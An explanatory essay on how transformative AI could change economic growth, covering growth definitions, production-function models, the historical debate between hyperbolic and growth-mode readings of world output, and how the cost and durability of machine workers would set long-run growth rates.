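# How fast could the economy grow with transformative AI? From modest gains to economies that double in weeks

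## What economists mean by faster, accelerating and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI able to do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. Economists disagree widely about what it would do to growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, while the economist Robin Hanson estimates that an economy run by emulated human minds might double every month. Much of this gap comes from different beliefs about what machines will be able to do. Some of it comes from vocabulary. "Acceleration" and "explosive growth" have several meanings in this literature, so economists who seem to contradict each other are sometimes describing different growth paths.

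### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown by about 3% a year over the last few decades, according to *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of that is population growth, so income per person grows more slowly. The familiar figure of 2% a year for the United States refers to income per person.

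Because growth compounds, a doubling time often gives a better feel for a growth rate than a percentage does. The doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate. An economy that grows 3% a year has a continuous rate of ln 1.03, or 2.96%, so it doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296 = 23.4 years.

| Growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.3 |
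| 15% a year | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 1,024 |
| One doubling a month (about 409,500% a year) | 1 month | about 10^36 |

The 30% row marks the threshold for "explosive" growth of GWP in Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Even a slower rate would be far outside anyone's experience. At 20% a year, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents, according to Harford (2025), *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* That would take about 34 years, over which growth of 2% a year would make them about twice as rich. Presumably no physical economy could double every month for a decade, so that rate can only describe a short episode.

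### Level effects, growth effects and explosions

In the long run, how a growth rate changes matters more than what it is at any one time. Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, distinguished level effects from growth effects. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Suppose a country removes an inefficiency that costs it 5% of output, which Lucas considers an enormous gain. If the benefit arrives over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate. In the standard model, even a higher saving rate has only a level effect. A thrifty society ends up wealthier than an impatient one but does not grow faster in the long run.

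AI could easily produce a large level effect. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19%, according to an illustrative calculation from Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Spread over twenty years, that rise would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and it would add nothing after that. Ten years in, an observer looking only at the growth statistics could not tell this from a growth effect.

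The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a growth effect. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the theory, describes it as a permanent rise in the global growth rate from near zero to more than 2% a year. Growth at the new rate is still exponential, so every doubling takes as long as the one before.

In super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In some cases, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is called a mathematical singularity. Trammell and Korinek give a simple case, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of whatever is growing. Suppose an economy like this first doubles in a year. Its growth rate has also doubled, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is 2, so infinitely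 many doublings fit into two years.

A growth rate can keep rising forever without producing a singularity, in which the level reaches infinity at a finite date. The usual models rule this out because they set the speed of improvement equal to a power of the current level, dA/dt = kA^p. If p is 1, growth is exponential; if p is even slightly above 1, there is a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that replacing the power with A log A makes growth faster than any exponential without a singularity. In one version of this curve, the first doubling takes a year and the next three take 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years. Seven doublings fit into the first three years and 1,023 into the first ten, but the doubling times shrink so gradually that their total still grows without limit. In general, growth of the form dA/dt = f(A) produces a singularity if and only if the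 integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, which adds up the time each small gain takes, is finite.

Hardly anyone expects infinite output. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. Like physicists, Ord treats a singularity as a sign that the model must fail before the date it predicts for the singularity, because something it leaves out takes over. Until it fails, the model may still describe growth better than an exponential would, and the economy could grow by a very large amount in that time.

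Definitions of explosive growth differ. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) define a "Type I" growth explosion as one in which growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at every date, and a "Type II" explosion as one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Neither definition sets a minimum growth rate. An economy whose growth rate rose by 0.01 percentage points every year forever would undergo a Type I explosion, while one that grew at a steady 35% would not, although it would exceed Davidson's threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter condition for explosive progress in AI software, requiring the technology's growth rate to keep growing at a sustained proportional rate. A temporary rise does not qualify, nor does a growth rate that settles at a constant.

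"Permanent acceleration" is the most ambiguous of these phrases, because writers use it both for a growth rate that rises and stays at the higher level and for one that never stops rising. When *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* denies that GPT-4 by itself will "permanently accelerate" growth, the ambiguity doesn't matter because the denial covers both meanings. In a positive forecast, however, the two meanings can imply very different levels of output. With continuous compounding, growth that jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there multiplies output about 400 times in a century. If growth instead starts at 3% and the rate itself rises by 3% of its value each year, it takes 23 years to reach 6%, but output multiplies almost 200 million times by the end of the century.

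### The production function

To work out which of these curves AI would produce, economists start from a production function, a formula that links output to the inputs that go into it. The most common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines, buildings and computers, and L is labour. A is the level of technology, which determines how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. In competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. The rest goes to workers and is called the labour share.

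The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek justify it by imagining a second Earth with all the labour and capital of the first, which would presumably double world output. The second Earth would not need to reinvent anything, since a design works as well in two factories as in one. If a larger economy also discovers more, A rises along with K and L, and output more than doubles.

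When only one input grows, each addition raises output by less. Take an economy with 100 machines, an output of 100, a fixed workforce and a equal to one third. The next hundred machines raise output by 26, the hundred after that by 18, and the following hundred by about 15. Capital has diminishing returns because each worker has more and more equipment to handle, so extra equipment helps less. Doubling output through machines alone would take eight times as many of them. Machines also wear out. An economy that invests a fixed fraction of its output eventually needs all of that investment to replace worn-out equipment, and growth stops unless technology improves.

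In growth rates, the formula is: growth of Y = growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L. If labour is fixed and capital grows in step with output, as it does in the long run when people save a constant fraction of their income, output grows at the rate of technical progress (the growth of A) divided by (1 − a). Investment therefore raises growth above the rate of technical progress, but cannot sustain growth without it. Lucas fitted this to the United States between 1909 and 1957. With a labour share (1 − a) of 0.75, technical progress of 1.05% a year yields growth of 1.4% a year per unit of labour.

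Cobb–Douglas also contains an assumption about how well machines can stand in for workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their relative use of it. For bicycle frames and wheels it is zero. However cheap wheels become, a manufacturer needs two per frame, and a warehouse full of spare wheels does not yield one more bicycle. For perfect substitutes it is infinite. Cobb–Douglas sets it at exactly one, and a more general formula allows other values:

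Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

This example gives machines and workers equal weight and leaves out technology for simplicity. The economy starts with one unit of each, and the number of machines then increases a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more machines could never push it past double. If the elasticity is 1, output rises tenfold. If it is 2, output rises thirtyfold and then grows almost as fast as the number of machines. Capital can therefore keep growth going by itself when the elasticity is above one, whereas the scarce input holds back the whole economy when it is below one.

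In a revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one or below. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have claimed that it is already above one, but Trammell and Korinek consider that a minority view. They point out that if it were above one, we should already see growth accelerating and labour's share of income falling.

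### Why growth has been steady, and why AI might change that

Jones observes that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, about a twentyfold increase. The Great Depression and the Second World War caused only temporary departures from this trend. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years without visibly changing it. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

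The economist Nicholas Kaldor described regularities of this kind in the 1950s and early 1960s, and growth theorists have tried to reproduce the "Kaldor facts" ever since. The two that matter most here are that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and that labour's share of income stays roughly constant.

Trammell and Korinek explain the pattern by the scarcity of workers. Capital accumulates as output grows, because people invest part of what the economy produces, but the supply of labour does not respond in the same way. The most profitable inventions therefore tend to be those that make each worker more productive, and in rich countries these have raised productivity by about 2% a year. Investment keeps capital growing at the same pace, so the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant. This explains why output, capital and effective labour grow together,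 but not really why they grow at 2% instead of 1% or 4%. The causes of technical progress remain poorly understood.

Automation makes the steadiness more puzzling. In a simple model by Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues take as their starting point, the exponent a is the share of tasks that machines perform. Two centuries of automation should then have raised a, and with it the capital share and the growth rate, but neither rose as much as the model implies. One possible reason is that people invented new tasks for workers about as fast as machines took over old ones. Another is that automated goods became so cheap that their share of the economy shrank.

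Jones also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without the great inventions of the past. AI might then be the latest such invention, keeping growth at 2% for a few more decades. So the long steady trend is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it first appears. It shows that very important technologies can leave the growth rate unchanged, but all of those technologies still needed people to work alongside them.

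AI might change this. An economy can invest to build more machines, but it cannot do the same for workers, who take about two decades to grow up. If a machine can do a worker's job, building it adds to K and, in effect, to L. Both inputs can then double together, and with constant returns to scale, output doubles too. Diminishing returns to capital stop growth when the workforce is fixed, but here they no longer do. Trammell and Korinek find that this holds under almost any standard assumptions, and that machines need not be perfect substitutes for workers, since an elasticity of substitution that stays above one is enough.

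### What the forecasts turn on

Whether AI pushes the economy over that line depends first on how much work it automates. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, labelled modest, substantial and extreme, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which affects output, wages and unemployment. Cost matters as much as ability. Trammell and Korinek point out that even if robots able to replace workers completely were feasible today, nobody would build them as long as renting one cost more than the wage. Cheaper robots or higher wages would change that.

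Once machines can do all the work, including making machines, the speed of growth depends on how quickly they can build more of themselves. If one machine produces enough in a year to build half of another, and the economy reinvests a fifth of what it makes, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year before wear and tear. Reinvesting everything would raise that to 50%.

Research could raise these figures further. AI that does the work of scientists and engineers would make A grow faster, and better technology would in turn yield more and better machines. But ideas tend to get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about AI itself, where each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. The growth rate keeps rising only if the feedback from better technology outweighs this growing difficulty.

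Some parts of the economy may stay slow however fast the rest grows. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Conversable Economist notes that software is about 2% of the US economy, so making all of it free would give output only a limited boost. AI does not create land, and firms and governments may take years to reorganise around it.

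## What long-run history shows about changes in the growth rate

The steady growth of the last 150 years is a short stretch of economic history. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. The growth rate has therefore changed enormously, and several researchers have used the historical record to ask whether it could do so again. Some see one continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Others see a few long eras of roughly constant growth, with transitions between them. Both views rely on very poor data for most of the period.

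### A curve that ends in infinity

The idea of continuous acceleration became famous in 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. Their curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They probably picked that exact day as a joke, but their argument was serious, and Roodman (2020) explains it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In exponential growth, a population's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If two halves of a population each grow by 1% a year, so does the whole. But people affect one another by competing for resources and copying each other's inventions. If the copying matters more than the competition, a large population will grow faster than a small one.

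The simplest equation with this property is the power law from the previous section, with the exponent written as 1 + B:

dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate is s y^B, which is constant if B is 0 and proportional to size if B is 1. To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate:

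y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

When B is positive, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a finite date T, and y is then infinite. In terms of the time remaining,

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

This is a hyperbola, and its growth rate is 1 / [B(T − t)]. With B equal to 1, the population grows by 1% a year when 100 years remain until T, 2% when 50 remain and 10% when 10 remain.

Von Foerster's curve had B close to 1, so in 1968, with 58 years to go, it implied population growth of 1.7% a year. Actual growth that year was 2.1%. The curve looked good for a while, but growth peaked in 1968. By 2020 the rate had fallen by half, as Roodman notes in an essay for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. To stay on the curve, population growth would have needed to reach about 10% by 2016.

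Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In a simple version of his model, output is Y = A L^(2/3), where A is technology, L is population, and land, which is fixed, accounts for the remaining exponent of 1/3. Before modern times, population rose whenever income climbed above subsistence, so income per person, A / L^(1/3), stayed roughly constant. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to L. The population growth rate is then also proportional to L, which gives the hyperbola with B equal to 1.

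Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. An earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee has much the same feedback between people and technology, but its growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity.

The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that comes with economic development, broke the loop. One explanation, which Roodman builds into his equations, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Higher output used to lead to more people and so to more ideas, but much of it now raises income per person instead, which doesn't add potential inventors.

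### The hyperbola with random shocks

Population stopped following the curve, but total output might still follow it. To find out, Roodman fitted the equation to GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, adding a term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. The shocks affect later growth. A plague, for example, can delay an invention by centuries, along with everything that would have followed from it. In twenty simulated histories that start from the conditions of 10,000 BC, one economy explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not done so by AD 5000.

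The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Starting from 2019 output, the median date at which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The probability that GWP never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but this is conditional on the equation continuing to hold, which is in doubt.

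The projected date doesn't change much if the ancient data are wrong. Multiplying or dividing the earliest output figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments to later ones, moves it only to 2043 or 2050. The choice of what to measure matters more. A fit to population alone, which includes the fall in birth rates, has a median date of 2175. The period covered also matters. One fit that starts a million years ago gives a date of 2060, but it also implies that early humanity had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off.

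The model's forecasts are least accurate for the centuries with the best data. Open Philanthropy's essay describes how Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its forecasts with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. At the last four dates, from 1990 on, output was low relative to the forecasts. These misses follow a pattern, whereas a correct model's misses would be scattered at random. The Industrial Revolution looks like a break with the past, and recent growth looks too slow and steady for the model.

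The slow growth also undermines the projected date. By the formula above, a hyperbola with B of 0.55 that ends in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged less than 4% since 2000. When Roodman ends the data in 2000, the median date is 2031, which was 31 years away, and with data through 2019 it is 2047, which was still 28 years away. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, also finds in a different output series that growth in the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend, which points to a massive acceleration.

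Roodman's theoretical argument does not depend on the date. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then raises each input from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. A generation later it would be 1,764. Growth accelerates because every input responds to output. Robert Solow's growth model, the standard one in textbooks, gets steady growth instead by assuming that technology and population grow at constant rates set outside the model.

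The obvious reply is that population no longer responds in this way. Once population grows at its own pace, Roodman's equations allow steady growth but don't guarantee it. He is not fully satisfied with this explanation, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. He therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

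He also doesn't expect infinite output. In one simulation he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up. The economy takes off about a thousand years sooner, but the boom exhausts the resources and output falls to zero. He infers from the infinities that the world economy is less stable than growth theory usually assumes, and that it could collapse as well as explode.

### A sequence of growth modes

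In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) instead interprets the history as exponential growth that very rarely switches to a much faster exponential. He revised the paper several times, and the detailed figures below are from the May 2000 version. The models are the same in the December 2000 version, but the forecast is worded differently.

Hanson's data come mainly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated world output back to a million BC. Almost none of that period has records of output, so De Long inferred ancient incomes from estimates of ancient population growth. He based this on the period from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He also put an extra factor of four into growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for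 new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with two newer ones, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points and covers two million years.

He first fitted a plain sum of exponentials, as if separate economies were growing side by side without affecting each other. It took four of them to get a good fit, and one has no obvious historical meaning. He then combined three exponentials with a more flexible formula:

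C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is the constant-elasticity form of the production function in the previous section, without the weights. The old mode is x and the new one is y. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, because total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode, y^a / (x^a + y^a), changes faster when a is large. He included a third mode by putting the result back into the formula as the new x.

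| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, flexible formula | Largest from (flexible formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson takes this to mean that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. New modes also start small. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming dominated world output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of specialised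 knowledge distinguishes the industrial mode.

The average error is 1.8% for the sum of exponentials, 1.7% for the flexible formula and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the growth modes more than it should, because those two models each have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

The world economy has never grown fast enough to double in 6.3 years. That is the doubling time the flexible formula implies once the industrial transition is complete. With a at 0.094, the weight on industry takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and in 2020 it was only 50%. For 2020, the formula implies that world output doubles every 12 or 13 years, with growth still rising. GWP actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Counting new and better goods at De Long's rate would shorten that to about 16 years, which is still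 slower than the formula implies.

Hanson got mixed results from a test that used only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicts a 35-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The flexible formula, which he prefers, predicts only a 22-fold rise because it puts the transition to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, but it arrives at nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years. He concludes that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

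### From past transitions to the next one

Hanson projects the next mode by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. He takes a third ratio from before human history, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode.

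The timing of the next transition is less clear. World output doubled between seven and eight times because of farming and about nine times because of hunting. Industry has already produced more than nine doublings, so if it had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Brain size doubled about 16 times, and a similar run for industry would last until 2072. If the count covers only the growth of the dominant mode itself, the three dates become 2067, 2075 and 2120.

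The change could look sudden even if it began gradually. In Hanson's illustration, the new growth mode has almost no visible effect in 2040 and raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

Hanson forecast faster growth in the December version than in the May 2000 version, but more tentatively. In May, he concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. By December, he had changed "will likely" to "could" and the doubling time to "roughly two weeks or less". The May abstract gave a doubling time measured in weeks, but in the December abstract he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" one measured in days. December's wording better reflects the strength of the evidence.

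The evidence is thin because world output has gone through only two such transitions. The third comes from brain size, which Hanson himself says isn't directly comparable. The three ratios are close to one another only in the flexible formula. Under the sum of exponentials, which fits the data almost as well, the same procedure gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Depending on the formula, then, the economy might double every two weeks or take four years. If the unobserved 6.3 years is replaced with the 15 years that Hanson took as the actual doubling time around 2000, the economy would double every three weeks to three months in the next mode.

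Hanson's forecasts from June 1998 show how unstable such projections are. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short announcement of his results, he expected a transition "within the next 50 years or so" to a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), an essay about the supply of and demand for investment, he thought historical trends suggested a switch to fast growth in about a century and a half. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change within a century or so. He thought the transition would take less than five years, after which the economy would double every month or faster.

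### How much the early data can support

Both readings depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses population figures from the same source and, for the earliest dates, multiplies them by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. His GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC is four million people times $400. De Long also built on Kremer's numbers. Because these series share the same guesses, a curve that fits several of them has weaker support than it seems.

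The evidence for the hunting era is weaker still. Hanson puts the population around 750,000 BC at half a million. Roodman checked the calculation behind this figure, which multiplies an inhabited area by a population density, and found that the two numbers given yield 9.65 million. The corrected figure may be no more reliable, but it would mean that more people were alive then than in 10,000 BC, and that the hunting economy shrank over that period instead of doubling every 224,000 years. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on this era and on early farming are "pretty poor".

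Garfinkel mainly questions the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates don't quite fit a smooth acceleration either, because they often show bursts of growth in particular regions, perhaps when intensive farming began there.

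He also doubts the mechanism in Kremer's model. Farming societies grew largely by clearing land, spreading crops and animals, and accumulating things like draught animals, so new ideas may have mattered less than the model implies. The population surge after 1500 owed a lot to potatoes and maize from the Americas, so it is hard to see it as the steady result of a larger population. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which trade raised wages in England, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. A chain of events like that could happen once and not be repeated.

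Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. One of his arguments is that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have multiplied it by about 13,000 before AD 1. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point before the industrial revolution. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the factor is about 100, which is quite plausible. Christiano accepts that the data are too noisy to rule this out. The conclusion that growth accelerated between the agricultural and industrial revolutions therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1.

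He still prefers the hyperbola, because three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the period after 1500 badly, even though the data are best for that period. Garfinkel replies that a messy transition lasting a few centuries would not look like a neat sum of exponentials either. He is drawn to a break because farming and industrial economies differed in so many ways, including energy, transport, education and political institutions. Christiano answers that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, unless something made them all change together.

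Roodman replies in the same discussion that Garfinkel often tests whether B equals 1, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepts the criticism. Kremer's own theory doesn't need a B of 1, and Garfinkel points out that if existing technology doesn't help new research, growth is proportional to population to the power of 2/3, which is still hyperbolic. The range Garfinkel found before 1700 includes both a constant growth rate and a B of 0.5, which is not far from Roodman's estimate, so we can't use the premodern population data to distinguish steady growth from a fairly strong acceleration.

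Roodman agrees that growth may have come in episodes, as his own model's errors around the Industrial Revolution suggest, but he objects that nothing in Hanson's model causes them. Taken literally, Hanson's model implies that the seeds of farming and industry were already present two million years ago, growing at fixed rates until they became large enough to notice. Hanson does suggest a cause. He says a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain the timing of past transitions, but it gives no way to calculate the next threshold.

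### If the hyperbola is wrong

Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating trend as evidence that this century could bring explosive growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks what would remain of the argument if better data disproved the trend. He still thinks the historical record fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If the trend were disproved, he would turn to growth modes. Hanson's extrapolation of these also implies a dramatic acceleration within about a century, though Karnofsky acknowledges there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

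Much of his case doesn't use the historical curve. Most standard growth models imply that growth would explode if machines took over both production and research, whatever happened in 10,000 BC. Losing the historical fit would remove some supporting evidence, but the validity of the theory would still depend on its own assumptions.

The long-run record also affects how much evidence to demand before believing that AI could change the growth rate. Growth looks steady over the last 150 years, so someone who considers only that period might demand very strong evidence. Karnofsky thinks either reading of the longer record addresses this objection, although growth modes address it a little less well. Garfinkel similarly thinks that even if growth has jumped only twice, the record alone should make at least one more jump more likely than not. He doesn't estimate when it would happen, and for most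 of history the wait between jumps was thousands of years.

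## Growth when machines can replace workers in production

The theoretical case for explosive growth starts from an economy much like today's, except that machines can do workers' jobs. The simplest version holds technology fixed and leaves out research. The machines still change how the economy grows, but how fast it grows depends on what they cost.

### Why returns to capital stop diminishing

Suppose an economy saves a fraction s of its output Y and loses a fraction d of its capital K to wear each year. It then adds sY − dK to its capital. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

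growth of K = s × (Y/K) − d

This holds with or without AI. Automation changes what happens to Y/K, the output from each dollar of capital, as capital accumulates.

Suppose each worker in an economy has $300,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year, a third of which goes to the owners of capital. People save 25% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Saving adds $25,000 of capital per worker in the first year and wear removes $15,000, so capital grows by 3.3%. But because the workforce is fixed, each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the last. Without better technology, growth stops when capital reaches about $645,000 per worker and output about $129,000, because all saving then goes to replacing worn-out capital.

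If machines can do everything workers do, investors can buy equipment together with the machine workers to operate it, so the hundredth batch of capital produces as much as the first. Once machines far outnumber people, output is proportional to capital, and Y/K stops falling. Economists call this the AK model, after the formula Y = AK, in which A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

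With Y/K constant, the growth rate above is also constant, and growth can continue indefinitely without new ideas. A higher saving rate also permanently raises the growth rate, rather than only the level of output.

Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for workers for this to happen. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey explains this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In the model, growth depends on the rate at which capital could expand by itself and the rate at which technology makes workers more productive. The economy grows at the slower of these rates when the elasticity of substitution is below one, and at the faster when it is above one.

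In a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, robots replace workers in making final goods, but only people and ordinary capital make the robots. Automation then raises the ceiling on output without producing lasting growth, because the supply of robots still depends on a fixed number of people. Growth continues only if robots also help make robots and, given plenty of capital, one unit of robot labour can produce more than one new unit.

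### How growth depends on the price of a machine worker

In Trammell and Korinek's model, a robot that replaces one worker has a fixed price. If that price is $100,000 in the economy above, investors divide their money between robots and equipment until the last dollar earns the same in both. With a capital share of one third, they spend $1 on equipment for every $2 on robots, so each robot gets $50,000 of equipment, a sixth of what a human worker has today. Output per worker varies with the cube root of equipment, so a robot produces a human worker's $100,000 × (1/6)^(1/3), or about $55,000 a year.

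The robot and its equipment together cost $150,000, so each dollar of capital yields 37 cents a year. The economy saves a quarter of that, about 9 cents, and loses 5 cents to wear, so it grows by about 4% a year.

| Price of a machine worker | Equipment per machine worker | Yearly output per machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | $0.37 | 4% |
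| $30,000 | $15,000 | $37,000 | $0.82 | 15% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $26,000 | $1.70 | 38% |

All three economies have automated everything, but only the last exceeds the 30% threshold for explosive growth. To reach that threshold, an economy would need machine workers that cost no more than about $13,400 each.

Machine workers may not sustain growth if they are too expensive. A worker in this economy earns about $66,700 a year, and a dollar of equipment earns 11 cents, so investors would start buying machine workers at any price below $600,000. But if the economy saves 25% of its output, machines that cost more than about $250,000 would not produce enough to replace themselves and increase in number. At those prices, full automation would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

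Growth is just as sensitive to how long the machines last. If capital wore out at 20% a year instead of 5%, the economy with $30,000 machines would grow by about half a percent a year instead of 15%. Measured payback times of factories and robots are therefore a better guide to growth than knowing that a machine can do a job.

These are long-run rates. In the model, owners can turn existing equipment into robots at no cost, so output would jump at the start. In a real economy, that adjustment would take years of construction.

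Even a very expensive machine worker would eventually become worth buying if technology kept raising wages. If each machine cost $2 million, investors would start buying once capital per worker passed $1 million. Capital per worker would take about 61 years to reach that level if it grew by 2% a year from $300,000. The change would be gradual, because the first machines would barely be worth their price. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labour share are likely at some point, even if there is no sign in current data that they are close.

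### Who does the saving

The example assumes that everyone saves 25% of their income. After automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so growth depends on how much they save. If they saved only 10%, the economy with $30,000 machines would grow by 3% a year, and the one with $100,000 machines would stop growing. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than wage earners, which would favour growth. But they also cite models in which retirees hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon.

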